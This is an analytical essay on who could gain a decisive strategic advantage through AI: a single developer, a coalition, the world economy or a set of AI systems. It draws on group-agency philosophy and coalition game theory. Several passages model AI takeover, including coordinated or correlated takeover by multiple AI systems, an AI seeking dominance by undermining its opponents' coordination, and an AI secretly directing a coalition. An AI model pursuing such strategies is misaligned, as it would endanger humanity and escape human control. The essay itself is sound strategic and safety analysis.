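# Who could gain a decisive strategic advantage: a single AI developer, a coalition or the world economy

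## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and why it matters who holds it

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which considers what might happen if machines came to outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. The idea has since spread to arguments about national power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

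"Actor" could mean a company, a state, an alliance of companies or states, or a population of AI systems that is no longer under anyone's control. Two people who agree about how AI will develop can still disagree about whether any actor could gain the advantage, because they have different kinds of actors in mind.

### The definition

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination, as Katja Grace (2014) reports in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on his book. The other advantages can include money, territory, allies and surprise.

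How large an advantage must be to be decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Today, much depends on nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that argues against a race to build superintelligent AI, holds that such AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear powers' ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

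Some later definitions are stricter than Bostrom's. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires the holder to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States might reassure other countries about its AI development, adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. An actor that led in March but lost its lead by June because it waited could have had a decisive strategic advantage under Bostrom's definition, but not under the one in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

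### Having it, using it, destroying and ruling

Bostrom separated the question of whether a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage from the question of whether it will use it. Whether the United States had such an advantage after 1945 is disputed. For a few years it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not try to conquer the world with them. In the discussion below Grace's post, a commenter named Joshua Fox suggested that it might have succeeded by bombing Soviet cities and replenishing its small stock while the Soviet Union was still off balance. Another commenter doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and the bombers would have had to get past a good air force. American restraint does not show whether an attack would have worked,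 since a government that saw even odds of supremacy and ruin would probably decline the gamble, whatever its true chances were.

An attack is poor evidence that the attacker had a decisive strategic advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes two AI systems, each of which could gain such an advantage if it prepared for long enough. The longer either one prepares, the more likely the other is to attack first. Each therefore has a reason to attack early, even with a small chance of success, if waiting would make that chance smaller.

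A state with a large nuclear arsenal can devastate a rival without being able to govern it, and the rival may be able to retaliate in kind. Sotala uses a separate term, "major strategic advantage", for enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk of serious global damage and at least ten million deaths. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, makes a similar distinction between kinds of weapon. An AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's critical infrastructure could confer sweeping advantages but leave that country's nuclear deterrent intact. A "strategic monopoly", as the paper calls it, would upend the nuclear balance and subject rivals to one state's will.

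A convincing argument that no AI system could dominate the world would not show that AI systems are safe. If an AI system launched an attack that killed most of humanity and destroyed the system itself, that would be a catastrophe even though nobody had gained control of the world.

The last related idea is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. "Singleton" describes how the whole world is organised, while "decisive strategic advantage" describes one actor's position within it.

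A decisive strategic advantage is one route to a singleton. Bostrom suggests that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies essential to its own security. Amadori and colleagues describe a more forceful version, in which the holder uses threats or military action to make every other AI programme stop. They also note that some proponents of the dominance doctrine hope instead that a coalition of democracies will get ahead and then press its rivals diplomatically to accept limits on the spread of the technology.

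A singleton can also form without one party defeating the others. Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, and he uses "agency" broadly enough to cover even a moral code that everyone follows. Support for a singleton might build gradually or follow a disaster, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the two world wars. Nor does a decisive strategic advantage always produce a singleton, since a holder that never acted on it would leave the world with as many independent governments as before.

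### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and diffusion

Whether anyone could get far enough ahead depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly the improvements spread.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Bostrom's model of the process, which *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier post in Grace's series, summarises, is a single equation:

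rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The system improves faster if optimisation power rises or recalcitrance falls. The important moment is crossover, Bostrom's term for the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. From then on, making the system smarter also increases optimisation power.

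Ordinary companies are far from crossover, as *Superintelligence 6* illustrates with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spend a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5 percent of their working time. The company saves 0.05 percent of its labour, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A feedback loop that weak takes a very long time to matter. If Google's products also did much of its employees' thinking, organising and driving, and all of them became 10 percent better at once, the gain could approach 10 percent and the loop would start to matter.

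"Takeoff" usually means the passage from AI of about human ability to AI that far exceeds it. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The reading-group post breaks his argument into ten steps and rejects it. It describes the most controversial step as the claim that a high rate of improvement before crossover leads to either explosive growth or an early crossover.

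Confusingly, the words "fast" and "slow" have a second use. Many writers call a takeoff fast when a breakthrough happens inside one small group, and slow when growth accelerates smoothly across a large firm or the whole economy. A slow takeoff in this sense can still include an intelligence explosion, and it could be over quite soon.

The speed of takeoff affects how much a given lead is worth. If takeoff lasts twenty years, a rival six months behind the leader stays close throughout, because six months is only a fortieth of that time. If takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes five months before the same rival begins. Grace reports that in Bostrom's historical examples the leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest followers, so a six-month lead would not be unusual. It is unclear whether a takeoff would be shorter than such a lead. *Against racing to AGI*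 (2025), which questions the supposed benefits of an AI race, raises the possibility that progress will be more continuous, with no single step in capability large enough to give a decisive strategic advantage. In that case, a system that could overwhelm today's defences might still face rival systems that are only slightly worse.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology to others through sale, copying, leaks, spying or independent discovery, erodes a leader's advantage. Some features of AI make diffusion easier. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom points out that software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others, and that staff and interns carry ideas between organisations when they move. However, he adds that copying an idea and putting it to work takes time and effort, so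 its originator may enjoy a brief monopoly even if it keeps nothing secret.

Theft may shorten that monopoly. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are stored in files that a spy can copy. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the major laboratories are unlikely to soon have security good enough to rule out such theft, and that a well-resourced competitor could keep catching up by stealing weights if it also had the skill to use and improve the model.

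In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime stay within one country or coalition. Anyone who expects AI to give a small group a decisive strategic advantage therefore has to explain why AI is an unusual technology. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

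### A coalition as just another project

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued against the conclusion that diffusion makes a single winner very unlikely. He considered the objection that the other projects would unite against the leader. He replied, in part, that this would be difficult and that a successful coalition can be thought of as just another project. If the coalition outgrew the leader, a single project, the coalition, would still have gained the advantage.

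Kokotajlo considered whether the entire world economy also counts as a project if a coalition does, and whether it already has a decisive strategic advantage. His answer was "maybe", though the description felt less accurate to him for the economy than for a coalition. He observed that almost everyone takes part in the economy, whereas only a few people would control even a broad coalition built around AI.

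Whether a takeover is possible can depend on whether we consider single developers or coalitions. Suppose that five developers each control a fifth of the world's advanced AI, and that taking over the world would require three fifths. No developer could do it alone, but any three could do it together, and there are ten possible groups of three.

The two statements call for different precautions. Someone worried about a single company would watch for a developer that pulls ahead of the others, and might welcome anything that keeps developers evenly matched. But that offers little protection against three companies acting together. Guarding against that means watching for mergers, secret agreements, shared owners, and governments that could take over several laboratories at once. Some measures reduce one danger but add to another. For example, a joint project that ends a dangerous race between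 developers also puts their combined resources under one plan.

Who counts as a single actor matters just as much if the danger comes from the AI systems rather than their owners. If all five developers ran copies of the same model, competition between the companies might conceal a single AI system, or many systems inclined to act alike. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of takeover: by one AI agent, by several that coordinate, and by several that act alike without any agreement.

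Four main candidates could hold a decisive strategic advantage: a single developer, meaning a company that trains frontier AI models; a coalition of developers or states that act together, though each could in principle leave; the world economy; and a set of AI systems, which might belong to one developer or many.

Three questions apply to each candidate. The first is whether it is one agent, in the sense that it can choose a plan and carry it out against opposition. Size does not guarantee this. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity, but the program could still lack a decisive strategic advantage because different parties controlled different copies. The second question is whether the candidate could win, given who would resist and what they could do. The third is who would control it. Bostrom distinguished the number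 of people who work on a project from the number who direct it, which can be far smaller. A coalition of several countries might employ hundreds of thousands of people but be directed by a dozen, or by an AI system that the dozen wrongly believed they controlled.

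## When a group counts as one agent

Grace pointed out that an AI program whose copies outperformed humanity might still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage if different parties controlled the copies, because the AI "may not be a strategic unit". For instance, a company might sell its AI to many organisations, each of which adapts its version to its own goals. In some sense the company's AI would have taken over the world, but copies working for one bank would compete with copies working for another, and together the copies would serve much of society.

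A strategic unit is a set of people or machines that can choose one plan and carry it out against opposition. Adding up the members' resources and abilities shows how powerful they would be as a unit, but not whether they are one. Left-handed people, about a tenth of the world's population, together have more money and soldiers than most countries, but they are not a strategic unit because they have no way to decide on a plan and no reason to want one.

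### Beliefs and goals of a group's own

*Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) argues that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents, over and above the individuals who compose them. This claim relies on a modest notion of agency. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) requires an agent to have beliefs, which represent how things are, and goals, which represent how it would like things to be, and to be able to act on those beliefs in pursuit of those goals. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. Left-handed people, as a group, do not.

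A shipping company can count as one agent. If its tracking system shows that a canal is closed and its contracts require delivery by Friday, its dispatchers can send the ships another way. The company can act on this information without any single employee knowing all of it.

A group can act together without being an agent. List excludes workers who go on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, because the individuals are still the ones who decide. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) illustrates the difference with people on a beach who see a child drowning. Nobody is able or willing to attempt the rescue alone, so they form a human chain into the water and save the child. Nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff, so we could only guess what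 helpful individuals would have thought of.

A company, by contrast, has standing procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change. Pettit describes these as a plan for making plans, and he calls the resulting ability purposive flexibility. This flexibility matters a great deal for a decisive strategic advantage, because a group trying to take over the world would have to succeed even as opponents deliberately changed the circumstances to stop it.

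A conscript army whose generals despise one another can count as one agent on the accounts given by Pettit and List. Pettit requires members to go along with the group knowingly, but not gladly, so someone who takes a job to avoid starvation still helps to make up the company. List allows for deep and continuing power struggles inside a group agent, as long as an observer still has to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

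### How majority voting can leave a group inconsistent

A group that decides by vote can end up with contradictory views even if each member's views are consistent. List and Pettit illustrate this in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) with an example from legal scholarship. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct would breach a contract of that kind.

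| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant wins if the judges vote only on the conclusion, but loses if they vote on the premises and then draw the conclusion. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group cannot always follow its members' views on every question and also keep its own views consistent.

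Three allied governments could disagree about whether to bomb a rival's data centres. Two think the rival is about to build a dangerous system and two think bombing would stop it, but only one thinks both and therefore supports bombing. If the alliance adopted every majority view, its official position would be that the threat is real, that bombing would end it, and that it should not bomb, so its commanders could not plan on that basis.

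The problem can also build up over months. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Its earlier votes bear on that decision, but there may be no majority for the cuts.

Replacing majority rule with another voting rule doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit want the group's views to be complete (it takes a position on every question), consistent (it never accepts both a proposition and its negation) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts). They prove that no procedure can guarantee all of this while also meeting three conditions:

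- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual views.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's view on a proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The example of the three judges shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so if two propositions have equally many supporters, the court must accept both or reject both. Three propositions have two supporters each: that the contract was valid, that there was a breach, and that these two claims are not both true. If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept that both claims are true even though it has rejected each of them.

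Larger courts have the same problem. Suppose that, of five judges, two accept both premises, one accepts only the first, one accepts only the second, and one accepts neither. Then three judges accept the first premise, three accept the second, and three deny that both are true. With an even number of judges, the problem also arises when half accept a proposition and half accept its negation.

### What it costs to repair the procedure

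Groups do act coherently, but they give something up to do it. The court can vote on the premises alone and let the conclusion follow, which List and Pettit call the priority strategy. This works if the members agree on which questions are the premises, but often they don't. It also gives members a reason to vote dishonestly. Judge 1 thinks the defendant is not liable, but this procedure will produce a verdict of liable. By pretending to doubt the contract, Judge 1 can reverse the majority on that premise and get a verdict of not liable.

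Another remedy is to give one person, or a few, the authority to settle conflicts. List and Pettit observe that company directors implicitly have this role, though shareholders can revolt. This makes the group faster and more coherent, but its members no longer count equally. Pettit notes that if one person dictates everything, the arrangement may be better described as a powerful individual than as a group agent.

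A group can also avoid contradictions by requiring more than a simple majority. If it faces k connected questions, it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. The court has three questions, so the threshold is more than two thirds, which with three judges means all of them. The judges in the example don't unanimously accept or reject any premise, so the court decides nothing. List and Pettit warn that such a rule would prevent a group from getting anything done in most situations. The problem would be worse in a conflict, because an opponent could paralyse a group that needs unanimity by winning over one member.

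Sometimes members' views fit a pattern that makes majority voting produce consistent results. Suppose the members can line up so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side and everyone who answers no is on the other. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group's views match that person's and are therefore consistent. Discussion may bring members closer to this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

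Pettit suggests a straw vote. The members vote on each issue as it comes up and check the result against their earlier decisions. If the result contradicts those decisions, they discuss which of the conflicting votes to give up. This leaves members more influence than a dictator would, but it takes time, and they might all refuse to change their positions. In that case, Pettit says, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

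### Bostrom's wider sense of agency

Bostrom's concept of a singleton depends on a much looser idea of what counts as an agency. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values and everyone who held them as a single agency, even if they never met to coordinate.

Bostrom would say the same of a self-enforcing moral code, such as one that tells followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another, the rest benefit from joining. Suppose a dealing between two followers is worth 3 to each of them, any other dealing is worth 1, and following the code reduces a follower's payoff by 0.5 per dealing. If a share p of the population follows the code, a follower gets 3p + (1 − p) − 0.5 per dealing on average, while an outsider gets 1. Followers do better than outsiders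 once p exceeds a quarter, and the code can then spread to everybody without a government. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society.

A singleton in Bostrom's sense can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. He says all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. He looks at what a world order can achieve, whereas List and Pettit look at how a group forms its views and acts on them.

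An advantage of Bostrom's approach is that it covers order without a central authority. If every AI developer refused to build some weapon because they all thought it wrong, the world would be free of that weapon, and it would hardly matter that nobody had decided this for everyone. The approach's weakness is that people can share values and still not know who should do what. Two drivers who both want to avoid a crash still have to know which side of the road to use. People without common procedures would have to improvise, like the rescuers on the beach, if something happened that their values or code did not cover.

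This weakness matters less for a singleton than for a decisive strategic advantage. A singleton has no serious rivals left, so it may never need to outmanoeuvre anyone, whereas an actor still trying to dominate the world has rivals who will look for situations it has not prepared for. List and Pettit's stricter idea of agency is therefore the better starting point.

Their account is still too weak on its own, because a chess club can satisfy it. It requires members to go along with the group but does not explain what stops them from leaving when somebody pays them to. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) offer one answer in *How to Count AIs*, which they developed for a legal problem. Using the law to deter AI agents directly from causing harm requires identifying units that persist, have coherent goals and stand to lose something.

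Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and be sued, and it could act only through a secure digital certificate. The AI systems with access to the certificate would have a strong reason to share it only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's money and computing power. Companies that chose badly would run out of resources, so Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like coherent agents.

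This prediction is based on incentives, and nobody has yet tested it on real A-corps. But it adds a point that the philosophical accounts mostly leave out, which is that members may stay together because they all depend on the same pool of resources. Somebody has to enforce the rules about who controls that pool, however, and a group trying to overthrow every government could not rely on courts to do so, as A-corps do.

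### Four tests

These accounts suggest four tests for a strategic unit:

- The members share a goal, at least for the task in question.
- They have a way to reach decisions that keeps working when circumstances change.
- They have the means to make members comply.
- They stay together when an opponent attacks them or tries to buy them off.

The shared goal can be narrow, and members can have different reasons for pursuing it. Soldiers may fight for pay, for their country or to avoid prison.

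The group's decision procedure has to be coherent, and in a conflict it also has to be fast. If it gives the group a recognised spokesperson, the group can also make promises and threats. Pettit explains that a spokesperson with real authority determines what the group intends rather than reporting it, so the group can't later claim that the spokesperson misread its intentions. The group can also pledge not to change its mind if it expects a large enough reward for keeping its word. Rivals can bargain with such a group and have reason to take its threats seriously.

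Members of a group may comply because of pay, punishment, loyalty or someone's control over something they all need. AI systems might comply because of how their developers trained them, though whether many copies of a model would then form one agent is a separate question.

The last test exists because an opponent will try to make the group fail the other three. A commenter on Grace's post, diegocaleiro, called this "promoting anti-coordination" and gave the Italian mafia as an example. By that account, the mafia ran legitimate businesses and controlled part of the police, but it also broke up coordination among the remaining honest police. An AI system seeking a decisive strategic advantage could do the same to its opponents. It would then need less power, because it would face many separate opponents instead of one.

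### A company, a cartel and an alliance

An AI company might have seven directors, four who want to sell access to its best model and three who want to keep the model secret and use it for research. The four win the vote. The other three may be furious, but the company goes on paying its staff, training models and signing contracts, and the losing directors cannot take a share of its computers. The directors disagree about what the company should do, not about who gets to decide, so the company passes the tests.

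A company can stop acting as a single agent, for example if the board dismisses the chief executive and most of the researchers threaten to leave as well. The company would then have two centres of authority, and until one of them gave way, outsiders could not be sure whose promises counted. A rival that wanted to stop the company would do best to act then, perhaps by offering jobs to the researchers.

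Suppose five firms secretly agree to keep their prices high. They have a common goal and may even meet to set the price, but each would earn more by undercutting the others. Each firm earns $10 million a year while the agreement holds. A firm that cheats earns $30 million in the year before the others notice, after which a price war leaves everyone with $2 million a year. Over T years, a firm that keeps to the agreement earns 10T million dollars, and one that cheats earns 30 + 2(T − 1) million. If we ignore interest, cheating pays when the firm expects the cartel to last less than three and a half years. If the others take two years to notice, the threshold rises to seven years.

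A cartel can't ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement, so its unity depends on how quickly its members can detect and punish cheating. If they shared sales records and each left a large deposit with a trusted intermediary, they would come closer to being one agent. Even then, they would be one agent only for setting prices, because their agreement wouldn't cover how to respond together to a war or a new technology.

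A wartime alliance usually has a stronger common interest, because its members may not survive defeat, but that interest can end with the war. In the discussion under Grace's post, Joshua Fox cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as cases in which a few hundred men had a decisive strategic advantage. Another commenter objected that many more people took part, because local rebels and malcontents joined the Spaniards, mistakenly believing they would keep a favoured position afterwards.

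The Spaniards and their allies could fight as one side against the existing rulers. But they shared no goal for who should rule next, and the allies evidently had no way to make the Spaniards do what they expected. Counting the whole alliance as the winner would describe the fighting correctly but misidentify who ended up in power.

### Degrees of agency

In each of these cases, whether the group counts as one agent depends on the task. On Pettit's account, there is a fact about what a group would do only in the situations its organisation equips it to handle. A cartel is equipped for very few situations, an alliance for more, and a government for more still. To take over the world, a group would have to fight or outwit its opponents, keep control of their territory and divide the gains, probably under severe pressure. A group that works well as a unit in ordinary business might not hold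 together for that. It is especially doubtful that the world economy could, since it has no board or general staff.

A group can also be more or less of an agent within a single task, and one rough measure is what an opponent would have to do to break it up. In the earlier example, five developers each control a fifth of the world's advanced AI, and a takeover requires three fifths. If exactly three of them join forces, an opponent needs to win over only one, and will choose whichever will take the smallest bribe. If four join, the opponent has to win over two. The larger group is therefore harder to stop by bribery, even though it has more members who might disagree.

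Whether a coalition counts as one agent also depends on how quickly it can agree on a plan relative to the length of the contest. A coalition that would take a year to agree can act as one agent in a contest that lasts a decade, but not in one that lasts a month. A very fast takeoff would therefore favour groups that already have a chain of command, whereas a slow takeoff would give looser groups time to build one.

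### The objection that group agency is only a manner of speaking

Some people doubt that groups are ever agents. They argue that when we say Microsoft intends to increase its profits, we only mean that its managers, directors or shareholders intend to.

List replies that social scientists can't explain what some groups do without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as rational decision-makers, and a profit-maximising firm may fit that model better than any human being. Scholars of international relations often model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List argues that if we need to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, which is also why physicists believe in gravity. The argument doesn't extend to the pedestrians on a street, since treating them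 as an agent explains nothing.

The discursive dilemma seems to support List's view. In the example above, two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable, yet a court that votes on the premises finds against the defendant. Someone who knew only what each judge thought about liability would predict the wrong verdict, but someone who also knew the judges' views on the premises and the court's procedure could predict the right one. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit make an invalid inference here. According to the paper, they conclude that facts about groups are not readily reducible to facts about individuals from the fact that a group's beliefs can differ from those of most members and can depend on what members think about other questions.

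Pettit holds that group agents are made, not born, and the philosopher Leo Townsend asks who makes them. If the members do it together, they seem to have acted as a group before they had any procedure for doing so. New coalitions face a practical version of this problem because they don't yet have an accepted way to settle disputes about how to make decisions. An opponent may therefore find them easiest to break up when they have just formed.

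The four tests can be applied even if groups are nothing more than their members and their rules, and the critics are right that the dilemma does not show that they are more. If a company's drones defeat a country in a war, the country has lost whether or not the company literally has intentions. A sceptic can restate every test in terms of individuals by asking who gives the orders, who obeys them, and what would make them stop. That version may be more useful, because anyone who claims that a coalition would seize power then has to name who would give the orders and explain why the others would follow them.

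## Why almost any large enough coalition could win, and how to make the concept informative

One of the cases Kokotajlo had in mind was a large country that grows quickly with the help of AI. Katja Grace replied that a decisive strategic advantage of that kind would not be very interesting, because anything almost as large as the world can have one. In the extreme case, everyone except one person could take over the world. There are about eight billion such groups, one for each person left out, and none of them is a cause for alarm. In Grace's view, the worry about AI is that an initially tiny entity might take over.

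### Winning coalitions

Game theorists have studied who can beat whom without asking who is likely to try. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, analysed games in which each coalition either wins outright or is completely impotent. A coalition in this theory is any set of players, even players who have never met. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, gives the standard definitions:

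- A game is monotonic if every coalition that contains a winning coalition also wins. Adding members never turns a winner into a loser.
- A game is proper if, whenever a coalition wins, the players outside it lose.
- A winning coalition is minimal if every smaller coalition inside it loses.

In the earlier example, five developers each control a fifth of the world's advanced AI, and a takeover requires three fifths. Of the 31 possible coalitions, 16 win: ten with three members, five with four, and one with all five. With 100 equal actors and a threshold of 51, about 46 percent of possible coalitions win, or roughly 6 × 10²⁹. Saying that a coalition of these actors could take over the world is therefore almost uninformative.

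It is more useful to know which actors every winning coalition needs. Suppose developer A has two units of computing power, B and C have one each, and winning takes three. A can win with either of the others, but B and C cannot win together. Shenoy calls A a veto player because A belongs to every minimal winning coalition. A company with the only factory for an essential chip-making machine might be a veto player even if it could not rule the world itself. If A could win alone and the others could not win without it, Shenoy would call A a dictator. Bostrom worries that a single AI project might become a dictator in this sense.

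*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) assumes monotonicity, meaning that "larger coalitions can do more". The condition concerns what the members could do if they all cooperated. A larger group can always imitate a smaller one by giving the newcomers nothing to do, even if they would otherwise slow everyone down. The condition doesn't cover a new ally who leaks secrets, because a spy does not cooperate. The assumption of full cooperation is also why a coalition of everyone except one wins so easily in the theory.

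### A plan that always works, or an answer to every plan

A coalition might be able to win only if it knows what its opponents will do. Suppose an alliance could dominate the world by capturing a rival's only advanced AI system. The rival can keep the system at either of two sites, and the alliance has enough troops to raid only one.

| | System at north site | System at south site |
|---|---|---|
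| Raid north | alliance wins | rival escapes |
| Raid south | rival escapes | alliance wins |

Whichever site the rival uses, there is a raid that would succeed, but no single raid succeeds in both cases. Aumann (1961), in *Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, drew this distinction for the payoffs that a coalition can secure. Restated for outcomes, it looks like this:

- A coalition is alpha-effective for an outcome if it has a plan such that, for every plan of the others, the outcome follows.
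- A coalition is beta-effective for an outcome if, for every plan of the others, it has a plan such that the outcome follows.

The alliance is beta-effective for capturing the system but not alpha-effective. Any alpha-effective coalition is also beta-effective, because a plan that succeeds against every opposing plan is a successful response to each of them.

The alliance could toss a coin to choose a site, which would give it an even chance of success whatever the rival did. Aumann notes that in two-player games the distinction between the two definitions disappears if the players may randomise and we look only at average payoffs. In the example, a rival that also tosses a coin escapes half the time, however the alliance responds, so both definitions give an average success rate of one half. But an even chance of ruling the world is not an advantage "sufficient" for ruling it, and the definitions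 still differ if success must be certain.

The difference can also remain when players randomise, if a coalition has several members and each wants a guarantee. In Aumann's example, two allies face a third player, and each side has two options. One combination of choices gives the first ally 1 and the second ally -1. Another does the reverse, and the remaining two give both allies zero. If the allies know what the third player will do, they can make sure that neither loses. If they don't know, the third player has a response to any plan they adopt, even a random one, that makes one of them lose on average.

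Applying Shapley and Aumann's definitions to world domination is an interpretation, since they were not writing about it. Bostrom's definition could mean either kind of effectiveness. The stricter definition in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. This most naturally means beta-effectiveness, because a countermeasure is a response to a move.

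A coalition can use a winning response only if it learns its opponents' move in time. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) explains how to represent a player who moves after seeing the opponent's move. That player chooses a rule with a response to each possible move. The alliance then has four rules available, and one of them, "raid whichever site holds the system", always wins. Beta-effectiveness when both sides choose blindly is therefore the same as alpha-effectiveness when the coalition moves after seeing its opponents' move.

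An actor that can't see its opponents' moves might predict them instead. *Scenarios and branch points* argues that the predictions must reach further ahead than communication delays and the opponents' reaction time, and that a slight edge in prediction is not enough. If the work of solving a problem doubles with every extra variable, an agent with a thousand times as much computing power as its rival can handle only about ten more variables. A requirement to have countermeasures against all possible moves is therefore very hard to meet, even for an actor with far more computing power than anyone else.

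### Can two powers hold the advantage at once?

A participant in the 2019 discussion of Kokotajlo's argument suggested that two actors could both have a decisive strategic advantage, since the United States and the Soviet Union both had arsenals that could cause extinction. Kokotajlo liked the point. Whether it is right depends on what each power can guarantee.

If the advantage means a plan that works whatever the opponent does, two opponents cannot both have it. *Beyond Ability* (2026), a paper on the logic of power, sets out the underlying principle, superadditivity. If one group can guarantee X and a separate group can guarantee Y, then together they can guarantee both X and Y. Suppose America has a plan that guarantees it will rule the whole world, and Russia has a plan that guarantees Russia will. If both carried out their plans at the same time, each country would have to rule the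 other, which is impossible. So at least one of the plans cannot guarantee its result.

The argument does not apply to destruction. "Russia is in ruins" and "America is in ruins" can both be true, so each country can have a plan that guarantees the other's ruin. Similarly, if any two of five nuclear powers could devastate the world, two separate pairs could "win" at once, so the game would not be "proper" in the sense used in the theory of simple games. When opponents can both win, we should check whether "winning" means being able to rule or only being able to destroy.

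Two opponents can also each have the power to block the other. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI superpowers are already in this position, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each can sabotage a rival's threatening AI project, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. If both can do this reliably, neither has a decisive strategic advantage, because neither can guarantee an outcome that the other can prevent.

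Two powers can each be able to win if they move first. Suppose that America and Russia could each disable all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack, but neither could do so after being attacked. Whichever attacked first would win. Until one attacks, both have a conditional advantage and, like the two AI systems in Sotala's example, a reason to attack early. The participant who raised the nuclear example expected a slow takeoff to be less dramatic, with several AI systems that each had an opportunity at a different time but were too uncertain to take it.

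If a decisive strategic advantage only required a countermeasure to each opposing move, as beta-effectiveness does, both sides in the raid example would have one. The alliance has an answer to each of its rival's choices, and the rival can answer each of the alliance's choices by using the other site. The winner would be whichever side first found out what the other was doing. To pick out a single holder, the definition must also require that the holder can see or predict its opponents' moves in time.

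The same example shows that disproving one side's advantage does not prove that the other side is safe, since neither the alliance's capture of the system nor the rival's escape is guaranteed. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) calls a two-player game "determined" if, for any set of outcomes, either one player can force the result to fall within that set or the other can prevent it. Real conflicts may well not be determined either. Even if no AI project has a foolproof plan for taking over the world, an imperfect plan might still succeed.

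### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Winning coalitions can contain smaller winning coalitions. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world economy. In his model, larger trading blocs grow faster, so any 51 of them could trade only with one another and eventually make the other 49 economically irrelevant. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If a bare majority broke away each time, the group would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2 people, neither of whom could outgrow the other.

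People who foresaw this might refuse to take part in the first split. Joining the 51 would raise each member's share of the world economy from 1 percent to almost 2 percent, but it would also show everyone that a majority may abandon a minority. A member of the 51 who ended up in the next minority would be left with almost nothing. They might all prefer a rule that no faction can outgrow the rest.

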